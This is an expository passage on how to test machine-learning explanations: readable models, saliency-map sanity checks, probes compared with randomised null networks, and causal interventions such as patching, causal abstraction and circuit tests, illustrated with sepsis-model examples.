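Even a readable curve shows only a correlation. In the pneumonia model, risk was lower for patients whose blood urea wasn't measured, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. Doctors can recognise that pattern, but others are ambiguous. The curve for age jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, but they could not rule out that the second was an accident of the data.

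Some models are readable in principle but too large or irregular to read in practice. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so its developers showed the six that mattered most for each patient. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that graphs for pairs of features are often so irregular that nobody can compare them with medical knowledge. Simpler models can have other problems. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that additive models that use only a few features can miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. They also found that different training methods can produce equally accurate additive models whose curves contradict each other.

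A tiny change in the data can produce a completely different decision tree. Suppose a tree starts with whichever question leaves the fewest errors among 1,000 patients. Asking about low blood pressure leaves 150 errors, and asking about high urea leaves 151. If a clerk then corrects the recorded outcome of one patient whom the first question had classified correctly and the second wrongly, the counts become 151 and 150. The tree now starts with urea, and every later question applies to a different group of patients. Its accuracy has barely changed, but a doctor who approved the old tree has to review the new one from the beginning.

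Rudin regards this variety as an advantage, since experts can pick the tree that makes most sense to them. By Mayo's standard, though, the chosen tree's plausibility is weak evidence that it is right, because with enough equally accurate trees to choose from, experts would probably find a plausible one whether or not its reasons were correct.

### Do readers notice errors?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing a model's workings helps people to catch its mistakes. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The simplest version of the model was:

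price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, 998 people used a model, and about half could see its formula. Everyone saw the same predictions. Those who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its good predictions no more closely than people with a black box did.

The last apartment was chosen to make the formula err. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the formula's price of $1,516,000 was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not (p = 0.003). The published statistics imply an average difference of just under $40,000, which is small but the opposite of what advocates of readable models would expect. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

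The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. In the fourth, it returned among people who got no warning but was not significant among those who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. The participants were not property experts, and doctors reading a model from their own specialty might do better.

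The researchers had read the model's formula, which added $350,000 for every bathroom however few bedrooms there were, and invented an apartment that it would overprice. Reading the model helped people who were looking for faults before anyone used it, but hindered people working on a case. A hospital with a readable sepsis model should therefore have specialists examine its curves before it goes live, rather than rely on the doctor who receives an alert to find its faults.

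## Testing whether an explanation describes the model

When no readable model is accurate enough, people who want to know what a black box relies on usually turn to post-hoc explanations. Rudin objects that such an explanation may use different features from the model it is supposed to describe. Testers can check for this once they have worked out what the explanation implies about the model.

### Heat maps, surrogates and probes

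The simplest heat maps colour each pixel of an image according to its gradient, which is how fast the model's score changes as that input changes. For a model with the formula

score = 3 × x₁ + 0.5 × x₂

the gradient is 3 for the first input and 0.5 for the second, so the map would show the first six times as strongly. In a neural network the gradients differ from image to image, and a computer calculates them by working backwards from the output.

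The gradient can miss a feature that matters. Suppose a risk score rises one for one with a blood value until the value reaches 1, then stays flat. For a patient with a value of 2, the gradient is zero, although the blood value has added 1 to the score. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two. With a baseline of 0, the gradient in this example is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the result is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full effect. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, which makes the picture sharper. GradCAM uses the gradients at a late layer and highlights broad regions. All these maps imply that altering the highlighted pixels would change the prediction more than altering others, a claim that could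 be false.

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the black box near one case. LIME, a popular method, builds one by making many altered copies of the case, running the black box on them and fitting a linear formula to the results. The formula's weights are the explanation. If temperature has a large weight for a sepsis patient, changing the temperature should move the forecast about as far as the formula predicts. A tester can change the temperature and rerun the black box, and the explanation is refuted if the forecast moves by a very different amount.

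A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept in a network's activations, the numbers that its internal units produce. For example, researchers run film reviews through a language model, record the activations at one layer, and train a probe to predict from them whether each review is favourable. If the probe does well on new reviews, the layer contains information about sentiment. The probe's accuracy does not show that the model learned to recognise sentiment during training or that it uses sentiment to make predictions.

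### Scrambling the model

An explanation of what a model has learned should change if the model loses what it learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested heat maps in two ways. In one test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down until nothing learned remained, and compared the heat maps at each stage. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The network with shuffled labels memorised more than 95% of them but could only guess on new images. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heat maps for CT scans as one trained on the real diagnoses, those heat maps could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

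The plain gradient and GradCAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using any model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After several stages of scrambling, a viewer could still make out the bird in one photograph, but the signs had changed, so pixels that had counted for the prediction now counted against it. Someone judging by eye could easily have accepted a map of a network with random weights.

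Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, disputed the result for Integrated Gradients, which they had helped to invent. They were answering an earlier version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which had ignored the signs of the pixel values in the maps and used images of handwritten digits, in which nearly 80% of the pixels are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a value of zero whatever the network, so any two maps of the same digit agree on most pixels. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the rank correlation between the maps before and after scrambling fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4, which is what random gradients would produce. When they kept the signs, it fell to zero. They said this showed that the evidence against the method was flawed, but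 not that the method was trustworthy.

A map may also stay the same because the picture contains only one thing to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that even an untrained network may respond mainly to the white strokes of a digit, which are also what a correct map should highlight. They designed tasks in which the correct maps for trained and untrained networks should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test, so it gave no reason to prefer either method. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too easy to be much use in choosing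 a method.

A method can even pass the randomization test by producing noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that random maps score extremely well, since two random maps have nothing in common. They also defend maps that change little when only the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomization. In their own test, they covered the highlighted regions with a blurred copy of the image and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient.

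Yona and Greenfeld's point can explain why a map survives when every layer is random, but Binder and colleagues' point about the lower layers cannot. Passing the blurring test does not prove that a map depends on the model either. In a photograph of a single object, an edge detector would also pick out the object, and blurring that object would probably lower any good classifier's score. The scrambling test is most informative when the tester knows in advance that the correct maps should differ, as with the espresso and the baboon. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two fixes for this test. One averages over repeated samples to reduce the influence of noise. The other avoids comparing two maps for similarity by measuring how much more complex the explanation becomes once the whole network is random.

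### Leavitt and Morcos on refutable hypotheses

Researchers had been using heat maps on medical images despite these doubts. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, blame a wider habit of relying on intuition instead of hypotheses that evidence could refute. Gradient methods naturally emphasise edges, and people find edges meaningful, so the maps look right whether or not they reflect the model. Few researchers had checked whether the maps help anyone. In one study that Leavitt and Morcos cite, heat maps did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about images. In another, the maps helped only slightly.

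Their other example is the study of single neurons. Researchers often describe a neuron by the inputs that excite it most and assume it handles that part of the network's task. A well-known language model had a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked whether a review was favourable, but other researchers found that disabling it barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment. Leavitt and Morcos had trained networks while discouraging neurons from specialising in particular classes of image. The networks worked largely without such neurons, and some became more accurate.

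They recommend stating a specific hypothesis, comparing the result with a baseline and measuring effects instead of judging pictures by eye. If an explanation is meant for people, researchers should also test whether it helps them. To show how a vague idea can become testable, they rewrite one claim about neurons that respond to particular features:

- Very weak: these neurons are the foundation of how the network functions. Nobody can say what observation would refute this.
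- Weak: if such neurons are important, researchers should find some. This could turn out false, but the neurons might exist without mattering.
- Average: if the network needs them to be as accurate as possible, disabling them should lower its accuracy.
- Strong: disabling neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on images of round objects, and by more for neurons that respond more strongly. If the network relies instead on patterns spread across many neurons, removing such a pattern should do more damage than disabling single neurons.

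The strong version specifies both the size of the effect and a rival explanation. Someone could similarly rewrite the claim that an X-ray model "looks at the lungs" as "blurring the lungs will lower the model's AUROC by more than blurring an equal area elsewhere".

### Replacing features with plausible alternatives

A claim that one feature mattered to one prediction can become a statistical test. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, compare the model's output with what it would have been if the feature had taken other plausible values:

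1. Run the model on the original case.
2. Have a second model suggest a value for the feature that fits the rest of the case, and run the black box with that value instead.
3. Repeat this K times and calculate p = (1 + number of replacements that score at least as high) / (K + 1).

If all 100 replacements lower a patient's forecast, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The replacements have to be plausible because a black box may produce odd forecasts on inputs unlike any in its training data.

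A case can have hundreds of features. Testing 200 irrelevant ones at the 5% level would produce about 10 false findings. Burns and colleagues therefore control the false discovery rate, the average share of reported features that are false findings. The standard procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth of N with a limit equal to the target rate times k/N. Suppose five features have p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.60, and the target rate is 20%. The limits are 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.20, so the tester reports the first three features.

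Generating hundreds of realistic replacements for each part of an image takes too long, so Burns and colleagues also devised a test that needs only one per feature. Replacing an irrelevant feature is as likely to raise the output as to lower it, so the number of large rises indicates how many of the large falls are due to chance. If replacing a feature lowers the score by at least 1 point in 20 cases and raises it by that much in 3, the estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 3)/20, or 20%. The mathematical guarantee requires independent features, but in simulations with a 20% target, the actual rate never exceeded 21.2%, even with correlated features. The tests found between none and 98% of the important features.

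An explanation can look plausible without identifying what the model relied on. An image classifier correctly labelled a photograph of two impalas, and LIME selected the impala on the left as the reason. A viewer would have found either animal a convincing explanation. But when Burns and colleagues replaced the left impala with generated background, the predicted probability of "impala" barely fell, while replacing the right one made it drop sharply.

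Bad replacements can cause false findings. In a picture of an airship, the second model filled a patch of sky so unrealistically that the predicted probability of "airship" fell from 97% to 81%, and the test reported the sky as important. The user can look at the replacement and see what went wrong. Replacements can also be too constrained. If a sepsis patient's record contains a blood culture result, the only plausible value for the culture order is "ordered". The test would then never detect that the model relies on the order, unless the tester replaced the order and the result together.

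### The dead salmon

Probes need a different comparison, because a probe is itself a trained model and can learn things that the network did not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the brain that appeared to respond to emotion, because it tested thousands of places without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 places and a 5% threshold, about 500 would pass by chance.

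The paper's AI version uses BERT, a language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. Researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence and looked for patterns that correlated with sentiment. Several passed the 5% significance threshold, although the randomized network had learned nothing. Correcting for multiple tests should remove these correlations, as it would have for the salmon.

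The researchers also trained a probe on the random network, and it predicted sentiment better than guessing. Correcting for multiple tests does not solve this problem, because the random network's output does contain information about sentiment. The network gives the word "terrible" the same random code every time it appears, so a probe can learn that this code goes with bad reviews. Better-than-chance prediction is poor evidence that BERT learned about sentiment in training. A probe trained on BERT should also score higher than one trained on a null model, which is a system known to lack the claimed mechanism and on which a sound method should find nothing.

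### A test against randomised networks

To carry out the test, researchers create B copies of the network with random weights, train a new probe on each and record its accuracy. These are the null scores. They then calculate

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high) / (B + 1)

Suppose B is 99 and the probe on the trained network is 80% accurate. If 3 of the 99 randomised networks also reach 80%, p is 4/100, or 0.04. If 20 of them do, p is 0.21, and the result is no evidence that training mattered. If none does, p is 0.01, the lowest value possible with 99 copies.

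The formula adds 1 because the trained network counts as one of the 100. If training had made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to rank anywhere, with a 5% chance of being in the top five. The same reasoning holds for any B, but a small B limits how strong the evidence can be. With 19 copies, p cannot be lower than 0.05. Testing several layers requires more copies. For 12 layers, the strictest common correction divides 0.05 by 12, which p can reach only if B is at least 239.

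The researchers applied the test with B = 100 to three concepts that people have looked for in language models.

| Concept | Model | What they randomised | Layers that beat the null models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | All weights | None |
| Parts of speech, such as noun or verb | BERT | All weights | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160m | Everything except the word codes | Final layers |

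Every layer of the trained network had easily beaten random guessing on sentiment, so comparing it with randomised networks instead reversed the conclusion. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its advantage over the randomised networks grew in the later layers, and a larger sample or a better probe might have confirmed that advantage.

The geography result depends on which null model the researchers chose. They kept the trained codes for words and word fragments, called embeddings, and randomised only the layers that process them. A probe could account for about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone, and 38% from the output of the last random layer. Much of the geographic information was therefore already in the embeddings, and the test measured only what the trained layers added. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested whether the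 model as a whole had learned any geography. The paper says researchers should report which null model they used, because each one tests a different claim.

### Readable features in untrained networks

A probe tests for a concept that someone has named in advance, whereas sparse autoencoders are meant to discover a network's concepts without that step. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. A language model is then given the passages that activate a feature and describes what they have in common, such as legal terms. To score the description, researchers check how well a language model can use it to identify where the feature is active.

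In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with versions that had random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the random versions received scores similar to those from the trained models. Scores fell to about the level of guessing when Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, so the procedure did not give everything a high score.

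The features were different, however. In the trained models, they responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random models, most features in every layer responded to only one or a few words. The score measured whether someone could describe a feature, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, keeping the language model trained and restricting what the autoencoder could learn. Autoencoders with random parts scored 0.87 for how readable their features were, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also did about as well (0.73 against 0.72) when their features were used to edit the model's output. In one version, the features could still move part of the way from their random starting directions,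 so that version was not a pure null model.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Four leading types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in these data, which would normally count as a good result. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so such a failure would go unnoticed there.

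### Why passing is a low bar

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting these errors "a low bar". Beating 99 randomised networks rules out the idea that an untrained network would have done as well as the probed one. The explanation could still be wrong in other ways, and incompatible explanations may all pass the same test, a problem known as non-identifiability. By Mayo's standard, the test is severe only against the error that the null model represents.

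According to the paper, researchers should therefore state exactly which behaviour they are explaining, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured the fit. They should also report how much the explanation changes with a different dataset or random seed. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. The tests need not take much computation, even for large models. Shuffling the labels or scrambling a few layers requires no retraining of the network, and 20 null models are enough for a p-value below 0.05.

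Suppose a hospital's sepsis model is a neural network, and a probe can tell from its activations whether doctors already suspect an infection. The probe does better on this network than on any of 99 randomised copies, so p is 0.01. This is good evidence that training made the doctors' suspicion easier to read from the activations. But the network might carry this information without using it, in which case removing the information would not change the forecast. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, note that neuroscientists have the same difficulty when they try to work out what a part of the brain does from recordings of its activity. The hospital has an advantage over them because it can change the activations directly and see whether the forecast changes.

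## Causal experiments on a model's internal parts

To test whether the sepsis network uses the doctors' suspicion, the hospital can run the network on a patient whose doctors suspect an infection, replace the internal values that represent this suspicion with those from a patient whose doctors suspect nothing, and see whether the forecast falls.

Researchers can record every value inside a neural network, change any of them, and rerun the same input with everything else unchanged. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) contrast this with the weather, brains and economies, on which scientists can experiment less freely. They conclude that experiments can hold claims about a network's structure to "the highest standard of rigorous falsification". Like formal verification, these experiments require the network's weights and a precisely stated claim.

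### Ablation

The simplest experiment is ablation, in which researchers disable one part of a network and measure how much worse the network performs. Later parts still need an input, so researchers replace the disabled part's output with other values. Zero ablation sets these values to 0, and mean ablation sets them to the part's average output over many inputs. Resampling ablation copies them from a run on another input, chosen at random.

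The choice of replacement value can change the result. Suppose an internal value is always between 4 and 6, and the later parts of the network work properly only in that range. Setting the value to 0 could ruin the forecasts even if variation between 4 and 6 doesn't affect them. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a method published in 2022, uses resampling for this reason. A resampled value is one that the network produces, but it is unrelated to the current input.

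An ablation can show that a part matters without showing what it does. If disabling a part makes sepsis forecasts worse, that part might have carried information about the doctors' suspicion, the patient's temperature or anything else the forecasts depend on.

### Patching and interchange intervention

Activation patching narrows this down by copying values from a second input that differs from the first in one known way. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, give an example using GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The model has to complete the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", and a sensible ending is above 73. To see which parts carry the starting year, a researcher can:

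1. Run the model on the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973, and store all the internal values.
2. Run it on the original sentence.
3. During this second run, replace the values at one part with the stored ones.

If the model now gives more probability to endings below 73, that part was carrying information about the starting year.

An interchange intervention also copies values between runs, but it tests a claim that predicts the exact output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The claim is that the network first computes S = a + b, stores S at a particular location, and then adds c. A researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6), where S should be 9, and copies the values at that location into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the claim is true, the output will be 9 + 3 = 12. If the output is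 still 6, the claim is false, at least for that location.

An output of 12 supports the claim, but the test is not very severe. All three numbers differ by 3 between the two runs, so copying any two of them would also give 12. Copying from (4, 9, 5) instead distinguishes these possibilities, as the table shows.

| What the location holds | Output when copying from (4, 5, 6) | Output when copying from (4, 9, 5) |
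|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| b | 9 | 13 |
| c | 9 | 8 |
| a + b | 12 | 16 |
| a + c | 12 | 11 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 18 |

Even an output of 16 does not prove that the network has already added a and b. If the location held the two numbers separately, copying it would move both and produce the same output. The researcher can check by trying to copy a alone, since there is no separate a to copy if the network has kept only the sum.

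### Causal abstraction

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to a separate part of the network, and changing a variable always has the same effect as making the matching change to that part. The algorithm leaves out most of the network's detail but correctly predicts the result of every such change.

Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report how often the two agree:

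interchange-intervention accuracy = swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer / all swaps tested

The score needs a baseline because, in a yes-or-no task where half the swaps leave the algorithm's answer unchanged, a location with no effect on the output would still score 50%.

A variable can also be spread over several internal values. Suppose two units hold 5 and 1, and the variable S is their average, 3. To set S to 9 without disturbing anything else, the researcher raises the units to 11 and 7, which keeps the difference between them at 4. Distributed alignment search, a common method, uses training to find combinations of internal values like this average. It is normally limited to linear combinations, which are weighted sums.

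Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tried the addition test on a real model. They trained GPT-2 small until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10, and then searched each of its 12 layers for the separate numbers, the three partial sums and the total. They could swap each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In between, the claim that the model had computed a + b was more accurate than the claims about the other two partial sums, but none was fully accurate. The claim that a layer held the total scored 100% in every layer, even early ones where the model had not added anything, because copying everything the output depends on always reproduces the other run's answer. A perfect score for this claim is therefore not evidence that the layer has computed the total.

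Pîslar and colleagues point out that a score such as 70% is hard to interpret, because the proposed algorithm could be mostly right or a completely misleading account of the network. They therefore apply each claim only to the inputs where it works and report how many inputs that covers. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, a combination of two claims was perfectly accurate for 88% of inputs, while neither claim alone was perfectly accurate for even half. The method guarantees perfect accuracy by selecting inputs for which the claims hold, so the informative figure is the 88% coverage.

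In a harder case, Geiger and colleagues studied two networks that judged the logical relation between paired sentences containing words like "every" and "no". The one based on BERT got 88% right, and the other, an older type of network, got 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT network partly followed the step-by-step logic that had generated the correct answers, but gave no sign that the older network did.

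### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention tests what one location holds. A full explanation also implies that the rest of the network doesn't matter, and causal scrubbing tests all these claims at once. Suppose a network receives three numbers, and a researcher claims that part A checks whether the first is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D reports whether either check succeeded. The third number and part C supposedly have no effect. Scrubbing works backwards from the output:

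1. Pick an input, such as (5, 6, 7). D should report "yes".
2. Pick a random input for which D should give the same report, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. For A, pick another random input whose first number is also above 3. For B, pick one whose second number, like the 0, is not.
4. Take everything that supposedly doesn't matter from unrelated random inputs.
5. Run the network on this mixture and compare its performance with normal.

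Redwood Research tests an explanation of a network by replacing some of the network's internal values with values from other inputs. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before. The score runs from 0%, the performance with randomly shuffled labels, to 100%, the normal performance. One test used a small network that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. According to the explanation, the network makes two checks. The explanation scored 84% to 88% when it specified the detailed workings of only one check, and 72% when it specified both. The more an explanation specifies, the more values the test replaces, and the full version combined values from up to 51 inputs.

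Another test concerned induction, in which a model continues a sequence it has seen before, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The standard explanation scored 35%, and a revised version that allowed information to flow along several additional routes scored 86%.

Causal scrubbing can still accept a wrong explanation. If every sepsis patient in the data who has signs of infection also has a blood culture order, the test cannot distinguish a part that detects the signs from one that detects the order. It can also score an explanation too highly when the explanation omits parts that suppress unreliable guesses and those guesses happen to be right on the test data.

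One of the method's developers later wrote that the team stopped working on interpretability because of these results. The developer thought that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of anything but a toy model, and that the method caught on slowly partly because it made explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that the method had confirmed explanations of some small networks, including one that did modular arithmetic.

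### Statistical tests of published circuits

Researchers often describe a circuit, a subset of a network's parts said to carry out a particular behaviour. To run a circuit on its own, they keep its connections as they are and patch all the others with values from an altered input. Shi and colleagues turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit does the task as well as the full model. The null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher than the model on 40% to 60% of examples.
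- Independence: nothing relevant remains once the circuit is gone. The null hypothesis is that the scores of the remaining network are statistically independent of the full model's.
- Minimality: the circuit has no unnecessary connections. For each connection, the null hypothesis is that removing it changes the score more than removing a randomly added connection does, over 90% of the time.

The tests covered six circuits. Two were artificial, made by writing a known program directly into a model's weights. Other researchers had discovered the remaining four in trained language models.

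| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two artificial circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction: repeat an earlier sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring: name the next variable in a code description | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object: say who received something | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than: choose a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The last two circuits are from GPT-2 small, while the induction and docstring circuits are from toy models. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections without making it any less faithful to the model. But both GPT-2 circuits reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

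In all three tests, a circuit passes unless the data show a flaw, so a test with few examples is not severe. Suppose a circuit outscores the model on only 35% of examples, which is outside the permitted range. It would pass the equivalence test about 96% of the time with 20 examples, but less than 10% of the time with 1,000. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often flawed circuits pass their tests of equivalence and independence, so the failures in the table are more informative than the passes.

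The results also depended on the ablation method. When values were patched in from altered sentences, knocking out all of GPT-2 small reduced performance on its two tasks less than knocking out the circuit alone. Setting the values to zero did not produce this result.

### Backup parts

Two parts of a network may be able to do the same job. Disabling one then changes nothing, and a tester may wrongly conclude that it had no role. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this the hydra effect. The hospital might disable the part carrying the doctors' suspicion, see no change in the forecasts and wrongly decide that the network doesn't rely on that suspicion.

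Duplicates can also make interchange interventions misleading. Suppose the adding network stores S in two places and uses their average. If a tester copies the value from only one place in the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3), the network averages 9 and 3 to get 6, then adds the third input, 3. The output is 9, rather than the predicted 12 or the original 6, even though the network does compute a + b. Copying both values at once would give 12.

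### Many explanations of one tiny network

Some networks are small enough for researchers to check every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether only the first is true or only the second is. The two methods use different intermediate calculations, so they are incompatible as explanations of the same network.

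The researchers found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly on their own. On average, each had about 536 interpretations in which every unit acted as a consistent logical step, for a total of 45,543. The researchers also started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, with 159 placements between them. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another.

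Non-identifiability was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

"Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Networks that learned several logical functions at once had fewer valid explanations, though the number stopped falling significantly after four functions. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They concede that large language models might behave differently, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

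### Mappings that fit untrained networks

To find a variable that is spread over many internal values, researchers need a mapping between those values and the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof's most important assumptions are that every layer still distinguishes between all possible inputs, and that each layer can be set to values that produce any given answer. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then work like a lookup table, supplying for each swap whatever internal values lead to the algorithm's answer. The resulting perfect score comes from the mapping and is not evidence of how the network works.

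The theorem covers only networks that can do the task, but experiments gave the same result for networks that could not. Sutter and colleagues used the indirect-object task, in which a model must complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, here "Juana". The algorithm they tested records the order of the names, then uses it to choose the answer. With complicated mappings, it reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on Pythia language models whose weights were still random.

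With linear mappings, the score came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and it rose roughly as the model learned the task. This suggests that linear mappings reveal more about the model, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify that intuition. Linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may have supplied part of the answer.

### Early layers or late layers

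Incompatible explanations also arise in ordinary practice, when analysts choose different settings for the same tool. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document each system's general logic. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Mahale asks whether two competent analysts would document the same logic.

Mahale searched for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of search method, ablation type, altered inputs, score, rule for choosing circuit size, prompt wording and prompt sample. Every option came from a published implementation. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule then classified each circuit by the layers it mainly used, which were the early layers in 47.9% of cases, the late layers in 43.6% and the middle layers in 8.5%. Two analyses picked at random would therefore give different answers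 57% of the time. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Circuits with 5,000 or more of the model's 32,491 connections always pointed to the early layers, while small ones usually pointed to the late layers. Among circuits of the same size, two analyses disagreed about the layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The searches therefore found real structure in the model, but analysts making different reasonable choices would still often have contradicted each other.

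Some of the circuits were also poor explanations of the behaviour. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits that small gave the right answer about half the time, which is no better than guessing between two names. Requiring circuits to reproduce the model's behaviour would have excluded them and might have reduced the disagreement. The study covers one model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat it on a Pythia model but had not yet done so.

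### How researchers could narrow the choice

One response is to restrict what counts as an explanation, for example by allowing only linear mappings. This prevents the mapping from performing the whole computation itself, but it will miss anything the network stores nonlinearly, and there is evidence that networks store some concepts this way. Sutter and colleagues therefore recommend linear mappings only when there is reason to believe the relevant features are linear. Another possible restriction is to prefer the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues found that this still left several candidates, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation.

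A mapping should also work on cases unlike those researchers used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested a complicated mapping on sentences with new names, its accuracy was low. Comparing the result with randomised networks, as researchers do for probes, would expose the same weakness.

Models with backup parts require more complex interventions, such as changing several parts at once. But the number of possible experiments grows quickly with the number of parts changed together. GPT-2 small has 156 main components, which form 12,090 pairs and 620,620 groups of three. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for the whole network and include causal evidence that the parts it omits don't matter. Causal scrubbing already tests part of this by replacing everything that is irrelevant according to the explanation.

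Analysts can also commit to their standards before they see any results. Mahale proposes that anyone who files an explanation with a regulator should first list the defensible settings and publish the rule that turns a circuit into a claim. The explanation would be acceptable only if a large enough share of the settings led to the same claim. Mahale's most lenient threshold was 80%, but the most common answer about layers reached only 48%. Requiring everyone to use the same settings would produce agreement more easily, but all the analysts could then make the same mistake. Under Mahale's proposal, a company could make its explanation look stable by listing only settings that agree, so someone else should check the list.

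Other researchers accept that several explanations may be equally good. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. On this pragmatic view, an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network. If the hospital only wants to stop the doctors' suspicion from raising the forecasts, it can use any intervention that reliably does so.

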